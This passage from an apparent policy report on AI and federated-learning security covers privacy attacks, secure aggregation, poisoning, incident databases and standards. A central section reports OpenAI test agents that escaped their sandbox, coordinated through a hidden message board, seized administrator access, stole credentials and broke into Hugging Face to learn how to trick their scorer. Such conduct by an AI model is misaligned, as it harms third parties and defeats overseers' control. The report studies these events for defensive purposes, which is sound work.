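An attacker may also not need a full record. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which can be damaging in itself if the study is about HIV. Partly for this reason, IMY, Sweden's privacy authority, concluded in 2023 that Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital would disclose personal data to each other if they combined their local models. The two healthcare providers wanted to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY thought extracting data would be "possible, albeit cumbersome", and limited its conclusion to that project. Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result, but that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to the technique.

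### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation computes the sum of the updates without showing any individual update to the coordinator. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the number is 7.3, a hospital with an update of 1.0 sends 8.3 and its partner, with 1.1, sends −6.2. Either message alone looks random, but together they add up to the correct total of 2.1. Five hospitals form ten pairs, and all ten secret numbers cancel out in the sum.

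Secure aggregation has little effect on accuracy, because it doesn't change the sum. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* reports an average error at an outside centre of 102.4 units without secure aggregation and 100.6 with it.

The drawback is that the coordinator learns only the sum of the five updates, −16. It can calculate the mean, −3.2, but not the median, which requires the separate values. It may suspect a problem, since earlier sums were probably near 5, but it cannot see which hospital sent the −20. A subtler attack would not arouse suspicion. If the fifth hospital sent 0, the sum would be 4.0, the same as if all five had honestly sent 0.8.

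The coordinator could repeat the sum without the fifth hospital, get 4.0, and work out that the missing update was −20. But it could use the same subtraction to read any honest hospital's update, so a secure system has to prevent this. Secure aggregation would not have hidden the two Swedish providers' updates from each other either, because each could have subtracted its own update from the total.

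It may not settle the legal question for larger groups either. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), another Swedish project, notes that the partial results may themselves need to be treated as encrypted personal data.

### Differential privacy

Even a correct sum can reveal something about one patient, especially if the attacker already knows most of the other records. Differential privacy limits how much. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

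Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the chance of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is recorded as HIV-positive. With δ at zero and ε at 1, the output can raise that estimate to at most e / (1 + e), or about 73%. With ε at 8, the limit is 99.97%, so a claim that a system "uses differential privacy" means little without the value of ε.

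To meet the definition, a hospital caps the effect that any one patient can have on its update, then adds random noise in proportion to the cap. The noise distorts small hospitals' updates the most. If a hospital reports the average of values between 0 and 1, a single record among 30 can shift the average by up to 1/30, and a standard method with ε set to 1 would add noise of about 0.033. For a hospital with 9,930 records, the noise would be about 0.0001. Each training round uses up more of the privacy allowance, so a long training run needs more noise than a single average.

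Secure aggregation reduces the amount of noise needed. If each of five hospitals protected itself from the coordinator separately, each might add noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the total noise would have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. If the coordinator sees only the sum, each hospital can add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the total will have a standard deviation of 1. This assumes that the hospitals add their noise and do not reveal it to the coordinator. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that people usually combine secure aggregation with added noise, because secure aggregation alone does not stop membership inference.

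However, noise makes harmful updates harder to find. If honest updates of 1.0 often arrive as 0 or 2, a harmful update of −1 will not stand out.

### Reconciling the protections

Hospitals can partly solve this by each capping their own update. With a limit of 2 in either direction, the −20 becomes −2, the sum is 2.0 and the mean is 0.4, which at least has the right sign. But under secure aggregation, the coordinator cannot see whether the fifth hospital applied the cap.

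A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem. It proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a hospital can prove that its hidden update is within the cap. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses such proofs to combine robust averaging with secure aggregation. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the coordinator has to prove that it compared the updates correctly, excluded those that failed a fixed test and averaged the rest. The proofs do not reveal the updates or how many the coordinator rejected.

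The main drawback is the amount of computation required, because the proof has to cover every weight in the model. The system in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* therefore relies on simple comparisons that take relatively little computation to prove, and it lost only a little accuracy under several poisoning attacks. A proof also cannot establish that a hospital's records are genuine, so a hospital that trained on false diagnoses could still prove that its update was within the cap.

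Another approach applies secure aggregation within small groups and takes the median of the group averages. Suppose a sixth hospital joins with an update of 1.0 and the coordinator sees only the averages of three pairs: 1.05, 0.95 and −9.5. The median is 0.95, so the attack fails. But the honest hospital paired with the attacker loses its influence, and each update has less privacy because it is averaged with only one other. With four hospitals there would be only two pairs, and the coordinator could not tell which pair included the attacker.

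Confidential computing avoids most of this overhead if the hospitals trust the chip, because protected hardware can compute an ordinary median without showing the updates to the coordinator. The table shows how each option treats the five updates before any noise is added.

| Method | What the coordinator sees | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | All five updates | −3.2 |
| Median | All five updates | 1.0 |
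| Secure aggregation | The sum, −16 | −3.2 |
| Secure aggregation with a proven cap of 2 | The sum, 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Median in protected hardware | The median | 1.0 |

### Two cross-border projects

Real projects have mostly relied on simpler measures. Choudhury (2025), in *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train*, describes a network of 12 hospitals in eight countries that trained a model to outline lung tumours on scans. The scans came from 2,078 patients, 472 of whom were held back for testing. In each round, every hospital trained for about 40 minutes and sent its model weights over an encrypted connection to a separate server, which averaged them in about a minute. The server accepted a model only with a token unique to that round. Researchers could download the final model but none of the intermediate ones.

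The project calls this machine a "secure aggregation server", but it receives each hospital's weights in full, without the masking described above, so the hospitals have to trust the company that hosts it. Choudhury argues that sending weights instead of gradients (the raw training signals) prevents a known type of leak, but this gives little protection against whoever controls the server, because they can recover each hospital's update by subtracting the weights the server sent out from the weights it got back. However, the hospitals trained for 10,000 steps per round, which puts their updates outside the conditions for Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack. The server had no special defence against harmful updates, since it used a plain average and a token proves only who sent a model.

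The platform that Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues built addresses a different risk, that a hospital might take part without permission. They installed it at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Every institution needs a certificate to connect, and in each round the platform checks that its ethics approval for that study is still valid. Signed logs make later tampering detectable. The platform gave the right answer in all 47 tests of these rules, but the team explicitly left harmful updates and leaks to other methods. The basic checks are still worth having, because the same group's earlier review found that 87 of 89 federated methods in healthcare did not authenticate the participating computers.

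### Pooling the data or sharing a finished model

The five hospitals could instead copy their records to a secure research environment, a facility where approved analysts can work on data but not take it away. Its staff can look for mislabelled scans and trace them to the hospital that sent them, which a federated coordinator cannot do. They can also train the model without noise or cryptographic proofs. But all five hospitals have to trust one operator, and a single break-in could expose every patient. As Choudhury points out, the hospitals also have to move all the data there first, which may be illegal across borders. Pooling is probably the better choice for a small group worried mainly about bad data, if it can legally move the data and has an operator it trusts.

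An even simpler option is for one hospital to train a model and send it to the others. They can test it on their own patients' data before using it, and nobody sees a long series of updates. The model may still contain a backdoor or reveal some of its training data, and it has been trained on data from only one country's patients.

That last drawback can be smaller than it sounds. Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, in *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, compared federated and national models on Danish and Norwegian registry data. These are their ROC-AUC scores:

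| Training data | Danish patients | Norwegian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries, federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |
| Denmark only | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norway only | 0.784 | 0.802 |

In the study by Wiqvist and colleagues, the federated model beat the Norwegian model on Danish patients, but the Danish model did as well as the federated one in both countries. The researchers conclude that federated learning made the model generalise better, but sending the Danish model to Norway would have achieved the same scores without joint training. Nobody could have known that in advance, but partners can easily find out whether they have anything to gain from exchanging updates by exchanging finished models first.

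## What do recorded incidents show about the scale of the problem?

Public records of AI incidents cannot show how often these attacks happen, which the ministries would like to know so that they can decide which defences to pay for first. A record can establish that a kind of attack has happened at least once, and a detailed one can show how long the attack took and who found out when.

### What the public databases count

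The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed somebody or nearly did. Journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, and editors review each one by hand. In March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The incidents include a driverless car that killed a pedestrian, a trading program involved in a sudden market crash, and a wrongful arrest that followed a facial recognition match.

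The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is much smaller and collects weaknesses rather than harmful events, with entries contributed by volunteers. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of concrete cases, two of them from 2025. In AVID, "vulnerability" also covers faults that don't involve an attacker. One of the 2025 reports, for example, concerns a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Its verdict on "This film was filmed in [country]" was biased by the country named.

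The OECD's monitor, the source of the doubtful LiteLLM total, is based on news stories. It labels an event an incident if it did harm and a hazard if it could have. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is a typical entry, with an AI-written summary and a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry is dated 20 July 2026, the day before it became public who was behind the attack, and the summary does not name them.

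### Why the totals are not attack rates

The number of incidents in a public database depends on four things:

recorded incidents = systems in use × harmful events per system × share noticed × share made public

The number of recorded incidents can rise even when the risk to each system stays the same. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 AI systems each have a 2% chance of a harmful event in a year, so 2,000 events are expected. If the owners notice half of them and 3% of those become public, an incident database gains 30 entries. The next year there are 150,000 systems, and greater press interest means that 6% of the noticed events become public. The database gains 90 entries, three times as many as the year before, although each system is as safe as it was.

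None of the three databases gives the number of systems in use. DSIT's breaches survey is better in this respect because it also counts businesses that had no breach to report.

Counting attacks is hard even without AI. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one dataset of 11,497 cyber security incidents worldwide over 18 months and another of 77,623 attack records over 14 months. That is about 640 a month in the first and 5,500 a month in the second, a gap that probably has more to do with what each team counted as an attack than with any change in the world. (The first dataset also covers 257 countries, which is more than exist.)

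Incident counts are also hard to interpret because incidents vary so much in size. The campaign that included the LiteLLM attack may have exposed 2,500 organisations, but a database could reasonably record it as one incident, the same as a chatbot insulting one customer.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) gives the best picture of which companies appear in these records. The study took all 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024, removed duplicates, sorted the rest by type of risk, and matched them against a list of 264 companies that sell AI products. It could link 320 incidents to 47 of the companies and none to the other 217.

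Those 217 companies are not necessarily safe. Of the 264 companies, 96 had no published way for an outsider to report a flaw, and journalists are less likely to write about failures at little-known companies. The database depends heavily on what people outside a company can see. Anyone can take a screenshot of an offensive answer, but the traces of a stolen credential or a poisoned dataset are usually in logs that only the company can read.

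That probably explains much of what Piao and colleagues found when they compared the incidents with companies' policies and academic research. The companies and academics mostly dealt with technical vulnerabilities, but most of the public incidents concerned content safety, meaning harmful or misleading output. The database also includes harms such as discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. Most of the incidents in its total are therefore not cyber attacks, so using that total as a count of attacks would overstate their number.

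Krawczyk and colleagues mention a study that documented 89 real-world attacks on machine learning systems, using the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. Even if all 89 came from the AI Incident Database, they would make up less than 7% of its current entries. This is a rough upper figure for the share of entries that are security incidents, since the study may have used an older copy of the database.

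A low count of recorded incidents doesn't mean that few occurred. Companies have reasons to keep incidents private, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, and some don't know they have had one. For example, the three hosts that Dragos found leaking prompts could not have reported the leaks before Dragos told them.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A well-documented case from July 2026 shows what a one-line entry leaves out. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its unreleased models could attack software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. During the tests, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model repository Hugging Face.

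Hugging Face published its first account of the incident on 16 July, before it knew who the attacker was. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August, and most of the dates below come from it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders were told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing |
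| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | On 6 July, a software supplier learns of a flaw in its product |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
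| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system | The public learns of the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI. Staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Hugging Face learns who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public learns who was responsible |

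The agents ran commands on 41 "production dataset server workers", as OpenAI calls them. A worker is a running copy of a program, and several can share a machine, so these may have run on fewer than 41 servers, though people sometimes describe them as 41 production servers. The agents also gained full control of at least one machine, collected passwords and keys for several of Hugging Face's internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories.

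This seems to have been a near miss for the organisations that download models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and checked that its published software was clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that this does not mean the intruder lacked the power to make changes. OpenAI's report shows that an agent did alter a private code repository and propose a change to the software, although the change never reached the live service. A human attacker with the same access might have been much more interested in planting a backdoor in a popular model.

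### What each company knew

OpenAI had at least three chances to see the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face, and different staff saw different parts of it. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to similar activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a damaged system, repaired it, and let the tests restart two days later. The agents were inside Hugging Face four days after the restart.

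OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June its monitoring raised an alert and people investigated it, but they misjudged what it meant and didn't pass their assessment on to the people who handled the next alert. If information about a near miss doesn't pass between teams in one company, it is unlikely to reach another company, and even less likely to reach another country.

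By 16 July, Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not where it came from or which model powered the system.

On 17 July OpenAI asked about the intrusion as a possible victim. No one connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own agents until 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also reported that its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

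Each company therefore needed the other's evidence to make sense of its own. If they had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have found the match then. During the delay, on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An earlier comparison might have prevented this, but it is impossible to be sure because OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first found the server's name.

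On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to say that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The company was still notifying the owners of those services at that time.

### How the account changed

OpenAI first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to find the solutions to the test, but a month later this explanation turned out to be incomplete. Most of the agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but saw a risk that the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to study the models' behaviour, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer did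 not check for cheating of this kind, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research later identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. A database entry written in July and never revised would give the wrong motive and lack these figures.

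OpenAI's August report seems at least partly trustworthy, since it contains embarrassing admissions and parts of it match what Hugging Face found independently. But OpenAI wrote it while facing possible legal action. Forlini points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July. That window covers the attack but leaves out late May, 27 June and 5 July, when OpenAI's staff might have prevented it. Outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI to learn who at the company knew what. The report also omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and has none of the code and system evidence that Hugging Face included in its technical account in late July.

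### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

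Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and calls its conduct a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office.

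These are one side's allegations, and the figure of 80 is especially hard to interpret because "losing control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another break-in. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face case. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, one developer's internal list is far longer than any the public has seen, and a researcher who counted only published incidents would see only a small and unrepresentative part of it.

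### What a legal duty adds

Hugging Face chose to publish within days, but many companies would not have. A legal duty to report can reveal cases that a company would rather keep quiet, such as a breach reported to Spain's data protection agency in September 2026. European Union law normally requires an organisation to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

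A regulator that receives such reports has a better basis for counting incidents than a database built on press coverage, because obscure companies must report as well as famous ones. But the duty applies only when personal data is involved, so the theft of a model's weights would not trigger it by itself, and neither would the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June. Organisations also can't report what they haven't noticed, so even full compliance would leave out the three hosts in Dragos's study.

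### How much time defenders have

According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after they could first run commands on a single Hugging Face worker. The first command ran on Saturday 11 July, shortly after 16:00 UTC. A security team that worked only office hours would have seen its alerts on Monday morning, more than a day after the agents gained that access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

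AI helped the attackers mainly by giving them many agents that kept trying. When one agent found a way in, it posted the method for the others, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it. A human team can share a discovery just as fast, but few teams have hundreds of people available on a weekend night.

A criminal's attack was apparently faster. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports a case that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker got in through a publicly reachable programming notebook, used credentials found there to go further, and copied a database in under an hour. Sysdig describes everything after the entry as "AI-agent-led".

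Neither case proves that AI sped up the attack. Proof would require a comparison with people attacking similar targets, since skilled people with good tools can also move quickly. The OpenAI agents had advantages that most criminals lack, including very generous computing budgets and reduced safeguards. They were also careless in ways that a spy would not be, and at times interfered with one another. The two cases show that an intruder may need only hours, or less than an hour, but they are too few to show how common that is.

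In June 2026, before the better-documented of the two cases, the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement on the subject. Their judgement is worth having because they can draw on classified cases, but outsiders can't check it, whereas they can compare the two companies' accounts of what happened in July. The statement is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't measure speed.

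Forecasts differ, partly because they concern different things. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a forecast of between 1,782 and 2,080 cyber incidents a quarter through 2026. The dataset behind it contains 11,497 incidents, or about 1,916 a quarter, so the forecast is for little change. Its data end in March 2025, well before either of the attacks above, and it covers the number of incidents, not how fast each one unfolds. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach abilities comparable to those of its agents soon. It is well placed to judge, though it also offers its models to defenders as part of the solution. The July intrusion makes OpenAI's forecast more plausible, but does not show how many attackers will use such models, or how well.

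Defenders can also use AI to save time. Reading 17,000 recorded actions at 30 seconds each would take one analyst about 142 hours, or nearly 18 working days. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. A small ministry may lack the machines and staff to do that, and would have to arrange in advance for someone else to do it.

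In the July case, OpenAI's responders found the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but nobody had told them that this was a reason to stop. Faster analysis would not have shortened that delay, which was the longest in the case. The agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the intrusion to discover that the agents were its own. OpenAI is now defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a test.

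## What do international AI security standards require, and do they reduce attacks?

OpenAI began to define who could stop a test only after its agents had broken into another company. Common security standards are meant to set such rules in advance, so that each developer doesn't have to learn them from its own accident. Evidence from ordinary cyber security suggests that a short list of basic controls prevents many common attacks, though probably fewer than the most quoted figure implies. Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence for AI.

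### Guidance, standards, certificates and laws

Guidance is advice, so the ministries' supplier can ignore it. A technical standard is an agreed specification that is precise enough, at least in theory, to check whether the supplier meets it. In certification, an assessor formally checks a product or an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate. A law creates a duty and usually a penalty.

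Contracts and laws can give a standard legal force without changing its text. If the ten ministries write a standard into their joint contract, a supplier that ignores it breaches that contract. Legislators can also refer to a standard in a law instead of including technical details that would be hard to update.

### The agencies' joint guidance

The first document with wide support was the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's NCSC released with its American counterpart, CISA, in November 2023. CISA counts 23 organisations that signed it, and ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security* lists 18 countries they came from, including every G7 country. Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea also took part, but China did not.

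The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. Their most important recommendation is that providers take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because users can seldom see enough of an AI system to judge its risks. That would help with the problem of the €40,000 safeguard that no single party wants to buy, but the guidelines are only advice and don't change who pays for a breach. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that contributed to the text, which probably made it more practical and may also have made it less demanding.

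The US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries. It added detailed measures for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own machines. The agencies advise these organisations to demand a threat model from the developer, inspect an imported model in a separate zone before using it, require two people to act together to access the weights, and be able to return quickly to the last version that worked. The guidance expressly excludes organisations that use an AI system run by others, as the ten ministries do.

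France's cyber agency, ANSSI, led the next document, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), for the Paris AI summit that February. Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* lists Canada, Singapore, Germany, Italy, Norway, the UK and Estonia among the co-signatories, and agencies from several other EU members and South Korea also signed. ANSSI wanted to cover both AI components and the wider systems that contain them. An organisation following this approach first considers what would happen if the AI failed, then decides how much autonomy to give it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* summarises the recommendations, which include mapping the AI supply chain and not letting AI systems automate critical actions. A ministry could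 still use AI to help prepare a critical decision, as long as a person took the final step.

The two later documents, on data (May 2025) and agents (May 2026), again came from Five Eyes agencies. The two documents with many signatories are fairly general, while the three with the most technical detail came from four or five English-speaking countries. This may be more because these agencies have long worked together than because they disagree with other countries. Signing a document doesn't oblige a country to make anyone follow its advice.

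### Three risks to data

Six agencies signed the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025): the same three American agencies as in 2024 and those of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Canada's agency had signed the deployment guidance but did not sign this document. The document groups the dangers under three headings.

The data supply chain is the route by which a developer gets data from other people. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain on the list and puts new content there, so the next developer downloads content that the list's compilers never saw. The agencies cite research that put the cost of buying enough domains at about $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for one. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled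 snapshot, so volunteers have no time to undo the change. The same research estimated that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Both attacks have good partial defences. The compilers of a list can publish a hash of every item, and a developer can discard any item that no longer matches. Wikipedia can take its snapshots in a random order, or hold back new edits until somebody has reviewed them. These defences don't help much with text crawled from the open web, because nobody has checked an original version to compare it with. The agencies tell organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot vet it.

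The second heading, maliciously modified data, covers deliberate falsehoods and the poisoning attacks described earlier. The agencies also include statistical bias and accidental duplicates, although neither needs an attacker. They recommend filtering out anomalies, securing the training process, and asking suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. Like a digital signature, such a certificate does not rule out undiscovered poisoning, even if it is accurate.

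Data drift, the third risk, is a gradual mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. For example, if a hospital switched a measurement to different units, a sepsis model would give wrong results for every new patient. Drift is not an attack, but staff who are used to drifting results may overlook one. The agencies suggest that slow changes probably mean drift and sudden ones probably mean tampering. That is a reasonable first guess for crude attacks, but it would not catch a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

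### Limits on agents

Australia's cyber agency led *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, with CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. They divide the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege: the agent has more access than its task needs.
- Design and configuration: for example, software checks the agent's permissions when it starts and never again.
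- Behaviour: the agent reaches its goal in a harmful way, such as blocking security updates to avoid restarting a server.
- Structure: one agent's error or compromise spreads to others that trust it.
- Accountability: so many agents contributed to a decision that nobody can tell which one caused the mistake.

In one of their scenarios, an agent installs software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because whoever installed it gave it permission to write almost anywhere. Least privilege would prevent this, because an agent doesn't need to change the logs to install a patch.

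The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. On that advice, the ministries should not let an assistant with access to negotiating drafts send email. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some important adopters have evidently gone further than the agencies would like. They admit that the relevant standards are immature and that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, so buyers have reason to be cautious when a supplier offers a certificate for an agent.

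### One assistant from design to retirement

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) turns much of this advice into a standard, EN 304 223. ETSI is a European standards body with members from around the world. TechUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the text to the 2023 guidelines and a British government code of practice. Under the standard's 13 principles, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a supplier can skip and still conform.

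Applied to the ministries' assistant, it would work like this:

1. Design: the supplier gives the assistant only those permissions on other systems that it needs. If its job is to send translations to colleagues, it gets no permission to email strangers.
2. Development: the supplier documents where its public training text came from. If somebody later exposes the poisoned treaty pages, it can check whether it collected them.
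3. Deployment: the supplier explains to users where their documents will go and who can read them. A ministry would then know if drafts were passing to another company, as Notion's transcripts passed to Fireworks.
4. Maintenance: the supplier logs what users and the system do.
5. End of life: the supplier securely deletes the data and settings, and involves whoever is responsible for the data.

All five are requirements, but some of the details that make them useful are only recommendations, marked by the word "should". The supplier "should" record the address and date of each web page used for training, which it would need for the check in the second step. It must keep logs but only "should" analyse them, so it could conform without analysing them.

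Some requirements are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they release, and anyone can see whether they have. They must also ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the requirement does not specify which attacks or how many. Claude Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in one test and failed on 36 of 40 tasks in another, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on it. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity, but an assessor still has to decide how strong the test attacker should be.

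### The formal standards and the law

ETSI published the first version as a technical specification in April 2025. ETSI (2025) counted 72 separate principles within the 13. The full European Standard followed in December, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. Adoption makes it the official standard in those countries, but nobody has to follow it. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. Britain's NCSC nevertheless points organisations to the standard for help with agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

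ISO and IEC, the main worldwide standards bodies, have concentrated on how organisations manage risk. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in general, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against either standard. They check for things like assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for correcting mistakes. A developer could hold both certificates and still release a model that follows instructions hidden in an email. ISO and IEC have also worked on ISO/IEC 27090, which addresses attacks specific to AI, but auditors cannot certify organisations against it because it is guidance and sets no requirements.

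America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a more modular approach. A NIST profile picks out the parts of a general framework that matter most for a particular use. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of another, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Control overlays are more specific than profiles, selecting and adapting individual safeguards from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Overlays are voluntary for private companies, but they could affect US federal agencies fairly quickly because those agencies already have to use the catalogue.

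Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Providers must guard against attempts to alter how a system behaves, including, where appropriate, poisoned training data, tampered components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Providers that fail to comply could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

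Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) describes the amending law that delayed it, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that the EU already regulates.

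Late standards were a large part of the reason. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write harmonised standards spelling out what the Act requires, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Providers can use another method, but must then show that it is good enough. Following the ETSI standard does not give them this presumption.

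| | ISO/IEC 42001 | ETSI EN 304 223 | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How an organisation manages its AI | AI models and systems, from design to disposal | High-risk AI systems in the EU |
| Testability | Good for procedures and records, poor for a model's resistance to attack | Good for items such as hashes and logs, poor for resistance to attack | Poor without harmonised standards |
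| Force | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The ministries' assistant would probably fall outside Article 15, because translating treaties is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect them, which may apply to the developer of the assistant's underlying model. That duty covers the model and the machines it runs on, so it would do little to prevent the assistant from having too much access to email. For the assistant itself, the ministries' contract is likely to matter more than the Act.

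### Do certified firms suffer fewer attacks?

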